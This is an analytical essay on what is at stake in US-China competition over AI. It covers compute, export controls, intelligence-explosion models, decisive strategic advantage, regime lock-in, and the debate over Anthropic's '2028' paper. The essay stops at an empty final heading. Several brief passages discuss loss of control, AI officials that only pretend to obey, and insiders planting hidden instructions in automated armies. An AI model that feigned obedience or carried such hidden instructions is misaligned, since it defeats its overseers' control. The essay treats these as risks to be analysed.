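# What Is at Stake in US-China Competition over AI: Power, Values and Global Governance in the Long Run

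## What the United States and China are competing over

The United States and China are far ahead of every other country in developing artificial intelligence (AI). Their companies compete for customers, engineers and chips, and both governments treat the result as a matter of national power. *The Real Stakes of the AI Race*, an essay in Foreign Affairs, describes a feeling in Washington, Beijing and company boardrooms that the winner will shape the rest of the century, but adds that none of the competitors has a clear idea what winning would look like. Some people think the outcome could settle the course of history for much longer than a century.

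The competition took its present form in under ten years. In 2017 the Chinese government published its New Generation AI Development Plan. That year Chinese firms received 48 per cent of the world's equity funding for AI start-ups, up from 11 per cent the year before, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). In October 2022 the US government restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the tools for making them. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) treats this as the turning point in American policy. In early 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up, released models that came close to the best American ones and let anyone download them. In 2026 Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times, in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech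 disputes linger*, expected a fourth meeting in Miami in December.

### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in almost every domain. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that superintelligence might be as far above people as people are above frogs.

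American officials have made the term "superintelligence" ambiguous. In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order's definition, quoted by Business Today in *'AI is like fake news'*, covers whatever US law already calls artificial intelligence, so an American official who speaks of super intelligence in late 2026 may mean an ordinary chatbot. Tom's Hardware, in *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), notes that scientists already use the term for something nobody has built.

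A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Building one takes compute, the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run a model. Governments care about compute because chips are physical objects that customs officers can stop at a border, which they cannot do with ideas.

The lead is how far one country's best AI is ahead of the other's, usually given in months. The United States is currently ahead, by three to nine months according to the estimates that Tom's Hardware collected in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Even a lead this short would matter a great deal if AI began to speed up its own development. Rendall and colleagues describe how AI systems might help engineers build better AI, which would give more help with the next generation, in a self-reinforcing cycle that researchers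 call an intelligence explosion. A country that entered it a few months early might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a superiority so great that it could impose its will on everyone else.

Lock-in occurs when values or institutions become fixed for a very long time and people can hardly change them. Loss of control occurs when AI systems act against human wishes and humans cannot stop or correct them.

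People also disagree about whether the two countries are in a "race", which strictly means a competition in which each side gives up safety or restraint to arrive first. American officials use the word freely. Trump's 2025 order on AI for scientific research, which Ballotpedia reprints in *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), describes the country as "in a race for global technology dominance". Rendall and colleagues, however, judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

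### Companies and governments

Private companies do most of the competing. In the US, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta build frontier models, Nvidia designs the leading chips, and Microsoft and Amazon run many of the data centres. In China, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai build models, Huawei designs AI chips, and SMIC manufactures chips. The American companies have far more money. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan's (2026) testimony to a US House committee, compares Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion in three years with the $650 billion that four American companies intended to spend in 2026 alone. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

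The two governments have different powers over these companies. The US government relies heavily on requests. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that Trump signed in June, sets up classified tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The head of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered", and a developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. Developers take part voluntarily, and one clause rules out reading the order as authority for compulsory licensing. The government has stronger leverage as a large customer and through export controls, which limit sales of chips, chipmaking equipment or computing services to another country.

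Beijing sets more of its rules in advance. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) describes three Chinese regulations, one still a draft at the time, that require developers to file with a state algorithm registry and pass a security self-assessment. *China's AI Policies* notes that the state also steers investment, partly through state-owned enterprises. Even so, Chinese officials bargain with industry. An early draft of the rules on generative AI would have applied the government's information controls to all training data. The Star, in *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026), reports that the final version of July 2023 applied them only to output visible to the public, which spared companies months of delay. Companies also sometimes refuse outright, as Alibaba and Tencent did when they declined to hand over data on their customers' loans (ChinAI, *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion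 Regs*).

An American "win" in AI would in practice be a lead held by a few private firms, and neither the US nor the Chinese government can assume that its national champions will do as it wishes.

### Five arenas

The United States leads in frontier models, and Chan attributes much of the gap to compute and capital. Chinese developers have responded by using their resources more efficiently. Many of their models activate only part of the network for each piece of text, which saves computation. Some developers also use distillation, training one model on the outputs of another to reproduce its abilities cheaply. American companies accuse several Chinese laboratories of distilling their models on a large scale. Chan takes the accusation seriously but doubts that distillation explains all of the laboratories' progress, since they publish real innovations that American researchers recognise.

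Chips and data centres form a second arena, and here neither country stands on its own feet. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures how few suppliers control each link in the supply chain. He uses the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which economists calculate by squaring each supplier's percentage share of a market and adding the squares. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, four equal suppliers score 4 × 25² = 2,500, and US competition authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. The use of frontier models scores only about 1,150. Further back in the chain the numbers climb steeply:

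| Link in the chain | Index |
|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | about 1,150 |
| Cloud computing | 1,410 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 8,100 |
| Gallium production | close to 9,800 |
| Machines that print the finest circuits | 10,000 |

The machines that print chips come from one Dutch company, ASML, which cannot sell its most advanced models to China because of restrictions the US government sought. Nearly all the gallium, a metal used in some semiconductors, comes from China. So each side can cause the other trouble. Akimitsu argues that the threat is losing supply, because these inputs are such a small part of the final cost that a higher price would hardly matter.

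The United States has most of the chips. Epoch AI estimates that 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone there and about 10 per cent to China. But data centres also need electricity, and there China has the advantage. It added over 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, by Chan's figures, while American companies complain that they cannot get enough power.

It is harder to say which country leads in domestic adoption, meaning the use of AI in ordinary firms, hospitals and factories. Chan describes a Chinese policy that puts adoption first, above all in manufacturing and robotics; one Chinese firm, Unitree, reported making over 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. A second Foreign Affairs essay, summarised in Russian by Minval Politika in *Скрытое преимущество США в сфере ИИ* ("The hidden American advantage in AI"), argues that the United States is well ahead. American companies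 use cloud computing more than twice as much as Chinese ones, and their market for business software is about ten times larger. Small Chinese hospitals that tried to use DeepSeek's models found that they had no information systems to supply the models with data. Cloud use, software sales and robot counts are only indirect signs of what AI does for an economy, but this evidence is enough to doubt the common view that the United States leads in inventing AI and China in applying it.

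The fourth arena is exports and standards, where the two countries compete over whose models, chips and technical rules the rest of the world adopts. The leading American companies mostly sell access to models that they keep on their own servers. Many Chinese companies release open-weight models, publishing the trained parameters so that anyone can run and alter them. Chan reports that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and that Airbnb's customer service relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. The American companies still earn much more. The US government also has its own export programme, and *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a study of open-weight release, sums up the policy as spreading American technology among allies while withholding chips and chipmaking tools from competitors.

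Military use is the area of competition that outsiders can judge least well. Chan notes that China's military and security agencies have long sought AI for both attack and defence. Nobody can count AI the way they count missiles, and Rendall and colleagues warn that the two sides may therefore disagree about which is stronger, to the point where both expect to win a war.

A country can be ahead in one arena and behind in another because each draws on different resources. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of chips and a great deal of money. Putting robots into factories takes suppliers of motors, batteries and sensors, and China has many of them. A weakness in one arena can also produce a strength in another. Chinese laboratories that lacked chips learned to make cheap models, which spread fast abroad because they cost little and anyone can download them. In Chan's account, American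 chip controls slowed Chinese AI in the short run but also drove Beijing to build its own chip industry.

Which arena matters most depends on how AI develops. If the competition depended only on compute and building the first AGI, Chan says, the United States would have the decisive advantage. If AI turns out to be more like electricity, which benefits whoever uses it widely and well, a few months' lead in the best model would matter much less.

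### What depends on the outcome

Arguments about the long-run importance of this competition concern five stakes.

1. Who holds power. At the extreme, one state gains a decisive strategic advantage and the present world of independent great powers ends. Short of that, the balance shifts between the two countries, and also between governments and the companies that own the models.
2. Whose values and institutions last. Wang (2026), in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, argues that Chinese models carry the Communist Party's information controls inside them, and that these controls spread as other countries adopt the models.
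3. Whether war comes. A state that expects its rival to pull far ahead may be tempted to strike first. Some analysts worry that advanced AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers and so undo nuclear deterrence. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks countermeasures could defeat such efforts even if a superintelligence directed them.
4. Whether humans keep control of AI. Rendall and colleagues fear that two countries in a hurry will both neglect safety, in which case the winner of the race might be the AI.
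5. Which international order results. The possibilities include American or Chinese predominance, rival technological blocs and common rules. In Shenzhen Xi called on both countries to keep AI under human control, as Global Times reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). At the same summit Trump vowed to oppose "globalist" regulation of AI, according to WFTV's *APEC serves as a backdrop as big power politics eclipse talk* (2026).

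These stakes can conflict, which causes much of the disagreement over policy. People who worry most about living under the other side's institutions have a reason to want a larger lead and to move quickly, while those who worry most about war or loss of control have a reason to want both countries to slow down. The two groups can want opposite policies even if they agree on every fact about chips and models.

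Each stake also has a short-term form, covering the next decade, and a long-term form that could last for centuries. Over ten years, power means market share, military strength and the ability to cut off a rival's supplies. Values means which chatbots people in Jakarta or Nairobi consult and what those chatbots decline to discuss. People can reverse all of this, though slowly. For example, Akimitsu attributes China's hold on gallium to refineries rather than geology, and other countries can build refineries.

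Claims that the competition could matter for centuries depend on an outcome that nobody can undo, such as human extinction, a permanent loss of control to AI, or a world government strong enough to prevent any successor. A lead of a few months would not obviously produce such an outcome. In most industries, laggards catch up by copying the leader, and some analysts expect espionage to erode any advantage in AI in the same way. Those who think a short lead could have permanent effects usually rely on an intelligence explosion, or on some other process that turns a small difference into a lasting one. Sceptics reply that even brilliant inventions take time to procure and produce.

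No one can observe the world of 2200, so the evidence about who is right is indirect. It consists of philosophical arguments, formal models, official documents, measurements of chips and AI models, tests of how AI systems handle political questions, the history of earlier technologies, proposals for new institutions, the diplomatic record, and surveys and simulation exercises. The firmest evidence, such as chip counts, concerns the present, while arguments about the most distant future have the least observation to support them.

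## Philosophical arguments that a lead in AI could have permanent effects

The argument that a short lead in AI could have permanent effects has four steps:

1. AI that does AI research speeds up progress in AI.
2. Faster progress turns a lead of months into a large gap in capability.
3. The gap gives the leader a decisive strategic advantage.
4. AI then removes what has ended regimes in the past, such as the death of rulers and their dependence on soldiers and officials.

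Much of the vocabulary for these arguments comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), and later writers have worked out more of the mathematics. Some steps in the arguments are much stronger than others.

### AI that improves AI

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion, in which each machine designs a better successor. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of this process may already be under way, since AI coding agents now do a crucial part of AI engineering.

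Whether this loop takes off depends on its returns. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from a common model in which A is some measure of AI capability and its growth depends on its current level:

dA/dt = kA^r

If r = 1, doubling A doubles the speed of progress and growth is exponential, with a constant doubling time. If r is below 1, growth is slower than exponential. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field takes the infinity literally. It implies that some factor outside the model must begin to determine growth before that date.

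Economists calculate r from two quantities. The first, λ, is at most 1 and falls when researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's work. The second, β, is larger the faster new ideas become hard to find. If AI research labour equals compute times software efficiency, and compute stays fixed, then r = 1 + λ − β, and the loop accelerates only if λ is greater than β.

That condition is hard to meet. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) uses λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4 for the economy as a whole. Those values would give r = −0.65, so the loop would slow from the start. The argument therefore requires AI software to be much easier to improve than technology in general. It may be, but we can't determine that from figures for the whole economy.

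Ord also asks how long each trip round the loop takes, which he calls the generation time. In an old toy model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI does the work of making computers faster. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings then take 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years. But if every trip round the loop takes at least, say, a week, only finitely many trips fit into four years, and capability stays finite no matter how much each trip adds.

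Ord thinks a minimum of this kind is very likely. A better way of training models takes months to develop, and a successor to today's best chip-printing machines could take decades. He finds it plausible that an intelligence explosion would begin with exponential growth at human speed, accelerate as AI takes over the research and the loops get shorter, settle into a faster exponential at machine speed, and finally plateau. Growth never becomes infinite in this scenario, but the argument about leads requires only that the doubling time fall a long way.

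Not everyone accepts that an intelligence explosion is likely. Rendall and colleagues count the philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* among the strongest pieces against it. Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson have written a reply. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) treats the central question as open, since better software might lead to still better software, or the gains might shrink with every round.

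MacAskill and Moorhouse make the broader claim that AI would speed up technology in general, probably fitting a century of progress into a decade. In their simplest model, this requires about 600 times as much research effort by the end of the decade. They raise the requirement to 10,000 times to allow for shortages of laboratory equipment and for experiments that can't be sped up, such as drug trials on humans. Their conservative forecast is that research effort would grow ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers, so the forecast could be a thousand times too high and still meet the requirement. They add that progress is an average across fields, so mathematics and computer science could account for the whole century of progress even if medicine did not advance. The arithmetic is fair, but a country that made its progress mainly in those two fields would not necessarily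 win a war against a country that hadn't.

### From months to multiples

If capability doubles every T months and a rival follows the same path L months behind, the leader's capability is 2^(L/T) times the rival's. The rows below cover current estimates of the American lead, which run from three to nine months.

| Lead | Doubling every 12 months | Every 6 months | Every 2 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
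| 3 months | 1.2 times | 1.4 | 2.8 | 8 |
| 6 months | 1.4 times | 2 | 8 | 64 |
| 9 months | 1.7 times | 2.8 | 23 | 512 |

A six-month lead is a modest advantage if capability doubles once a year, and a very large one if it doubles every two months. This is the strongest part of the argument, since it follows from the definition of a doubling time. It is also why Ord thinks AI that improves AI would make a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

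When two countries follow the same growth path, the ratio between their economies grows only while the doubling time is getting shorter. If both grow exponentially at the same constant rate, the ratio stays the same, however high that rate is. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the accelerating case with two economies that both grow as e^(t²) and differ only in that one started one time unit earlier. The ratio between them is e^(2t+1), which is about 20 when t = 1 and about 150 when t = 2.

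If growth eventually flattens out, as Ord expects, a rival on the same path reaches the same plateau L months after the leader, and the ratio between them falls back to 1. The lead then has a permanent effect only if the leader does something irreversible before the rival catches up, or levels off at a higher plateau. A higher plateau is possible because the ceiling might depend on a country's chips or training data, or on flaws in the AI it started from. But in that case the lasting difference comes from those factors more than from the length of the lead.

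It is also unclear what doubles, because, as Ord points out, capability has no natural unit. Researchers usually measure chess programs in Elo points, and progress on that scale has been roughly linear. Converting the points into the odds of beating a fixed opponent makes the same progress exponential. "Eight times as capable" could mean having eight times as many AI researchers at work or winning eight chess games for every loss, and neither measures military advantage.

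The formula also assumes that the rival gets no help from the leader, which is unlikely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that if returns to compute and data diminish, advancing the frontier is harder than catching up with it, and that laggards can distil the leader's models. Laggards can also steal the models. AI companies are generally thought to be at 2 or 3 on a security scale from 1 to 5, where 5 means safe from the best-funded state spies.

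If capability is doubling every two months, a rival that steals a one-month-old model cuts the capability gap from 8 times to 1.4 times. But the rival still needs chips to run the model, and the United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, so a Chinese laboratory could run far fewer copies of it than an American one could.

One reader of the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expects espionage to get much harder once AIs do the research, because no human would hold the important secrets, human spies would have no office to join, and the leader's AIs would be better at stopping cyberattacks. The point about human spies is good, but the one about cyberattacks assumes that the leader uses its best AI for defence before anyone steals the model's weights.

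### Whether the gap would be decisive

Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as one large enough to achieve "complete world domination". A country can be richer and better armed than all its rivals and still be far from having such an advantage.

People usually have the military route in mind. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, predicts that superintelligence will give a decisive military advantage, comparable perhaps only with that of nuclear weapons. The biggest problem for this route is that the rival already has nuclear weapons. A leader that found and destroyed 99 out of 100 enemy warheads could still lose a city to the last one. It would need near-perfect success on the first attempt, against an opponent that knows what is coming and can hide, move or add to its forces. This makes James Fearon's view that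 countermeasures would keep deterrence intact look more plausible than the opposite view, though nobody can be sure what a superintelligence would discover.

Another difficulty is that weapons take time to build. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite the political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who think that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI and robots could produce an "industrial explosion", in which automated factories build more automated factories and human labour no longer limits output.

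Their own figures show how much this depends on the speed of growth. High-tech factories now take one to three years to build. In one of their examples, the stock of automated factories doubles about every two and a half years. At that rate, a six-month lead gives 2^(6/30) times as many factories, or about 15 per cent more, which would not be enough to conquer a rival. In another example, a $100,000 robot that works around the clock pays for itself in under six months. If the stock of robots doubled that quickly, the same lead would give twice as many robots. They think growth could eventually be much faster, since fruit flies can double their total mass in less than a week, but they acknowledge that requirements such as planning permission could slow industrial growth.

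A gap in AI software could open within months, while a gap in physical weapons would probably take years. The leader therefore needs to keep its software advantage long enough to turn it into an advantage in weapons. Meanwhile, its rival can steal or copy the software, build more warheads, sabotage the leader's data centres or threaten to bomb them.

Davidson (2025), in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?*, a post for the research group Forethought, examines a route to dominance that involves no attack. If growth keeps accelerating for long enough, the leading country eventually produces more than 99 per cent of the world's output. Fearon's objection is weak here, because submarines can't stop another country's economy from growing. However, Davidson concludes that the leader could do this only if it tried hard to, and he leaves aside whether other countries would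 use force to stop it. A nuclear power whose share of the world economy was shrinking to a fraction of one per cent would have strong reason to consider force.

It is also uncertain which country this route favours. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that an authoritarian state might expand its industry faster, because it can save and reinvest more of its output or ignore environmental rules. China already adds electricity capacity and factories faster than the United States does. The United States could therefore lose a contest in industrial growth that its own lead in AI models started.

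Economists also disagree about whether an early lead in AGI would last. RAND describes two views. In the first, rivals invest and imitate as they have with other technologies, so the lead erodes and the only uncertainty is how quickly. In the second, AGI could let the leader entrench its position and permanently limit what its rivals can do.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think supporters of racing assume there is a level of capability at which AI defeats anyone who is even one level behind. Progress may instead be continuous, so that level 30 beats level 15 but level 16 does not beat level 15. A country would then need a very large lead, and the only obvious source of one is an intelligence explosion. They also argue that a country has a decisive advantage only if it controls its AI, and that its people are most likely to lose control during an intelligence explosion. The leading country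 might therefore not be the one that benefits.

This is the weakest step in the argument. The military version has to overcome nuclear deterrence. The economic version avoids that problem but would be slower, and everyone could see it happening.

### How AI could make a regime last

Dictators have always needed people to command their troops and collect their taxes, and those people can desert. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a ruler whose soldiers, police and officials were AI systems would no longer have this weakness, provided the systems were truly loyal to him. AI could also search huge amounts of surveillance data for dissenters and might become an accurate lie detector.

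Death is the other great threat to a regime, because successors change things. AI matters here because people can copy it exactly. Religions and constitutions have lasted for centuries partly because scribes and printers could reproduce their texts, but each generation interprets those texts in its own way. A regime could save a snapshot of an AI that shares its values and keep replacing its officials with fresh copies, so that the interpreter stayed the same as well as the text. MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest that states might use AI to make irrevocable commitments, which would bind them even if they all came to regret them. They point to *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, for the fullest treatment of the subject.

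If a regime's chance of being overthrown in any one year is p, its chance of lasting n years is (1 − p)^n, so it is likely to last for a very long time only if p is very small.

| Yearly chance of overthrow | Lasts 100 years | Lasts 1,000 years | Lasts 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically zero |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Anything with a 1 per cent risk of ending each year has almost no chance of surviving for a thousand years. If AI cut that risk a hundredfold, surviving that long would become likely. Whoever rules when the risk falls could therefore matter for a very long time.

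Even then the regime would not be permanent, because any constant yearly risk of collapse, however small, eventually brings it down. A regime has a real chance of lasting for ever only if the risk keeps falling, fast enough that the yearly risks add up to a finite total. Suppose the risk is 1 per cent a year in the first century and halves every century after that. The yearly risks then add up to 2, and the regime has about a 13 per cent chance of never falling. If the risk instead stops declining at some level above zero, the regime will eventually fall.

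Nobody knows whether AI would cut the risk a hundredfold, and there are reasons to think it would add new risks. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that automated armies could make coups more likely. An insider could plant hidden instructions, and a successful cyberattack could give the attacker control of the army, whereas an ordinary attack would only damage it. A human army is hard to seize because thousands of people would all have to agree, but an army or civil service of identical AI copies has a single point of failure.

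The loyalty of AI officials is also in doubt. There is no agreed method for giving a very capable AI the same goals as its owner, and a regime that relied on AI before having one could end up with officials that only pretended to obey. Even loyal AI officials, if preserved as they were in 2040, would eventually face a world their makers never imagined. The regime would then have to update them, which would make change possible again, or leave them as they were and govern badly.

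Holden Karnofsky has argued that this could be the most important century in history, partly because AI might make societies stable for billions of years. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, on his blog Cold Takes, he names lock-in as one of the weakest parts of his case and describes his main discussion of it as "pretty hand-wavy". By the formula above, for a society to have even a 37 per cent chance of staying stable for a billion years, the yearly risk must be no more than about one in a billion. It is hard to see what evidence could support such a low estimate.

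### Which steps a permanent effect needs

A lead in AI could have large effects even if much of the argument for permanent effects fails. If AI research speeds up and turns a lead of a few months into an eightfold gap, the leader could gain enormous wealth and bargaining power, and hundreds of millions of people could live differently for decades, even if no country dominates the world and no regime lasts forever. An intelligence explosion isn't strictly necessary either, since a country could build a large lead slowly, with more chips and better engineers.

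Unless a country builds its lead slowly, it must complete all four steps to fix the world's institutions permanently. It needs world domination because a foreign rival could otherwise bring down its regime, and durable rule because its empire would otherwise fall. If each step had an even chance of success once the earlier ones had succeeded, the chance of completing all four would be about 6 per cent. A critic can fairly call that unlikely, and a supporter can fairly reply that 6 per cent is a lot when the outcome would last for millennia.

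AI could have permanent effects in other ways, some of which don't require either country to win. Both governments could use AI to entrench themselves at home, leaving a world divided between two regimes that neither outsiders nor their own citizens could remove. The great powers could agree on a global government to manage the dangers of AI, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think its constitution might last an extremely long time because no competing state would remain. Humans could also lose control of AI, in which case it would hardly matter which country had been ahead.

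A temporary lead could also have lasting effects if the leading country used it to acquire property. Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's energy, so a country that claimed the rest of the solar system first could dwarf all the others without fighting them or making them poorer. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to Russia's expansion under the tsars, who were able to take land partly because they had better weapons. Russia still holds most of that land and draws power from it, long after the tsars' regime ended.

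## Arguments about whose values would shape the future

Even if a lead in AI could have permanent effects, it matters which country leads only if one would produce a better future than the other. Much American writing on AI policy assumes that the American-led future would be better. In 2025 a short post on the forum LessWrong, *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, asked whether anyone had justified this assumption. (CCP is the Chinese Communist Party and USG is the US government.) The person who posted it was neither American nor Chinese and wanted to know how a foreigner would live under each country's AGI.

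Whether American or Chinese values would be better for the future depends partly on the standard used to judge them. Someone who cares most about political freedom will compare the two countries' political systems. A utilitarian, who judges outcomes by total wellbeing, will ask how many people would live good lives over thousands of years. A Kenyan might care more about how each government treats Kenya than about how it treats its own citizens.

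### The case for a democratic lead

Like MacAskill and Moorhouse, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects AI to free rulers from their dependence on human enforcers. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he worries most about four uses of AI: swarms of autonomous drones, surveillance that could list everyone who disagrees with the government, propaganda from AI agents that have learned about a person over years, and strategic advice from an AI he calls a "virtual Bismarck". He argues that a state that had all of these while other states had none could become almost impossible to overthrow, and might conquer everyone else.

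Amodei ranks the CCP as the worst threat because China combines strong AI companies, an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state. He puts democracies with advanced AI second, ahead of other undemocratic countries with large data centres and of AI companies such as his own. He compares democracies to an immune system, which protects the body but occasionally attacks it. He would still arm them with AI because he sees no other way to resist autocracies, but he would forbid them to use it for mass surveillance or propaganda at home.

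Amodei also thinks a balance of power would not be enough, because each autocracy could still use AI to repress its own people. This is a serious concern, but an American lead would not by itself free anyone in China. He suggests that a dominant coalition of democracies could contain autocracies and limit their abuses. To limit abuses inside China, the coalition would have to coerce a nuclear power or keep it short of chips for a very long time.

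Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, applies similar reasoning to American policy. It has four main premises:

1. AI capable of transforming economies and armies will probably exist by 2028.
2. The political system in which developers build the best AI will shape the rules and norms for using it.
3. Compute largely decides who builds the best AI. Chinese companies stay close only because they have talented researchers, smuggle chips, rent data centres abroad and distil American models.
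4. A close race puts pressure on companies and governments to neglect safety, so a large American lead would be safer than a small one.

Anthropic then describes two versions of 2028. In one, the US government has closed the loopholes and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones. That lead gives democracies time to set the rules, and Chinese companies sell AI abroad only to a few autocracies. In the other, the US government has failed to act and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Beijing puts AI to use faster than Washington does, and cheap Chinese models running in Huawei and Alibaba data centres give the CCP influence over much of the developing world.

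Even in the paper's bad scenario, which describes near-parity, the United States is slightly ahead, although Anthropic's announcement of the paper mentions China "even overtaking America". The paper therefore compares a large American lead with a small one, and the difference in value between those is probably much smaller than the difference between an American-led and a Chinese-led world.

Anthropic says only that a lead of 12 to 24 months "may be possible" and gives no calculation for the figure. If capability doubled every six months, such a lead would make American models 4 to 16 times as capable as Chinese ones. The paper's evidence is stronger for a chip shortage at Chinese companies, whose own executives complain about it, than for the claim that tighter controls would add a year or more to the lead.

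Anthropic also has a commercial interest in these policies. It asks the government to restrict its Chinese competitors' supply of chips, to punish companies that distil its models, and to promote American AI abroad. The Decoder reported in January 2026 that critics accuse the company of stoking fear to limit competition, and that others point to its $200 million contract with the Pentagon. Amodei himself tells readers to watch AI companies closely. The conflict of interest is a good reason to want independent evidence for the paper's less certain claims, especially the size of the lead, though it does not refute the argument.

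### Jeffrey Ding's reply

About two weeks later, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding disputed seven of the paper's assumptions in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his newsletter ChinAI. Ding, who grew up an evangelical Christian, compares Anthropic's certainty to religious dogma.

Ding first questions the forecast of when transformative AI will arrive. In January 2025 Amodei expected it in 2026 or 2027, and the paper now gives 2028. Ding has worked on AI governance since 2017 and has heard throughout that time that AGI is two years away. Earlier wrong forecasts are a good reason to ask what the policy would do if this one were also wrong, though they don't show that it is. Ding argues that export controls look worse if AI takes a decade or more to affect national power, because China would have time to build its own chip industry and free itself from future controls.

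Ding also doubts that countries would put new AI to use quickly. Anthropic claims that a government could field a new military capability within weeks. Ding studied more than ten earlier general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, and found that they spread slowly. Electricity took decades to change armies, and its main effects were on communications, transport and logistics. He also cites a recent case from OpenAI, where three engineers built a software product without writing any of the code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's bad output, and an army would have far more to reorganise than a team of three.

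This history is strong evidence that entire armies won't transform rapidly, but weaker evidence about cyberattacks, which need few people and no new equipment in the field. Anthropic's argument depends heavily on the possibility that self-improving AI could spread faster than earlier technologies. Ding allows that it might, but he spends little time on the possibility, as one of his readers complained.

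Ding's best objection is that it is a big leap from China keeping pace in AI to repression taking hold around the world, though he thinks AI surveillance is a real danger. The internet did not liberate China, Russia or Iran, even though many Americans once expected it to make countries democratic. He quotes the internet governance scholars Christopher Yoo and Alex Mueller, who think Chinese infrastructure is equally unlikely to make governments repressive if they have not already embraced authoritarianism. The two countries' technologies also mix, as when Perplexity, an American AI company, offered its customers a version of a DeepSeek model with the censorship trained out.

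Ding and Anthropic could both be partly right. Chinese AI might have little effect on governments that respect their citizens' rights but make repression easier for those that do not. In that case, the harm from Chinese exports would fall mainly on people who already live under autocrats. That would be bad, but much more limited than the leading country's values spreading everywhere.

Ding is also unconvinced that a large American lead would be safer, and points out that tighter chip controls would make it harder for the two countries to cooperate on safety. If Anthropic is right, the United States can extend its lead and reduce the risk of losing control of AI at the same time, but if Ding is right, it may have to choose between them.

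### How a lead might spread values

Neither side of that dispute says much about how a country's values would spread to the rest of the world. In *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (2026), Bill Drexel, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, describes three ways this could happen.

Drexel calls the most popular view breakaway dominance, in which one country gets so far ahead that its power and culture spread together, as British law and language did after the industrial revolution. People who hold this view have little reason to consider what values American AI should have, because they expect American values to spread as a result of the lead. Drexel thinks a lead that large is unlikely for either country, since Chinese companies have usually stayed within months of American ones.

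In the model of encoded values, AI products carry the values built into them. Chinese regulations require AI systems to uphold "core socialist values", and cheap Chinese AI models are already spreading abroad. Drexel thinks the United States has no equally clear idea of what democratic AI should be for. He adds that American AI may weaken democracy more than it strengthens it, through deepfakes, political manipulation and algorithms that promote extreme content.

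Drexel's remaining model is emergent control regimes, in which rivals gradually build shared rules, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for nuclear weapons. The American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years, and he credits diplomacy more than the monopoly for the American victory in the Cold War. He thinks the United States is better placed than China to lead on rules for AI because it has more allies and more experience with this kind of diplomacy. He recommends focusing less on dominance and more on the other two models, starting with a presidential council or congressional commission on democratic AI.

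Drexel's example of the internet raises a problem for the encoded-values model. American engineers designed the internet to resist central control, and China turned it into a tool of censorship. He concludes that values do not survive on their own and that governments have to promote them. But if China could remake an American technology to suit itself, other countries can remake Chinese models, and open-weight models are especially easy to alter. Encoded values would then matter most in places where people lack the money, skill or desire to change the models they download.

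### Comparing the two systems

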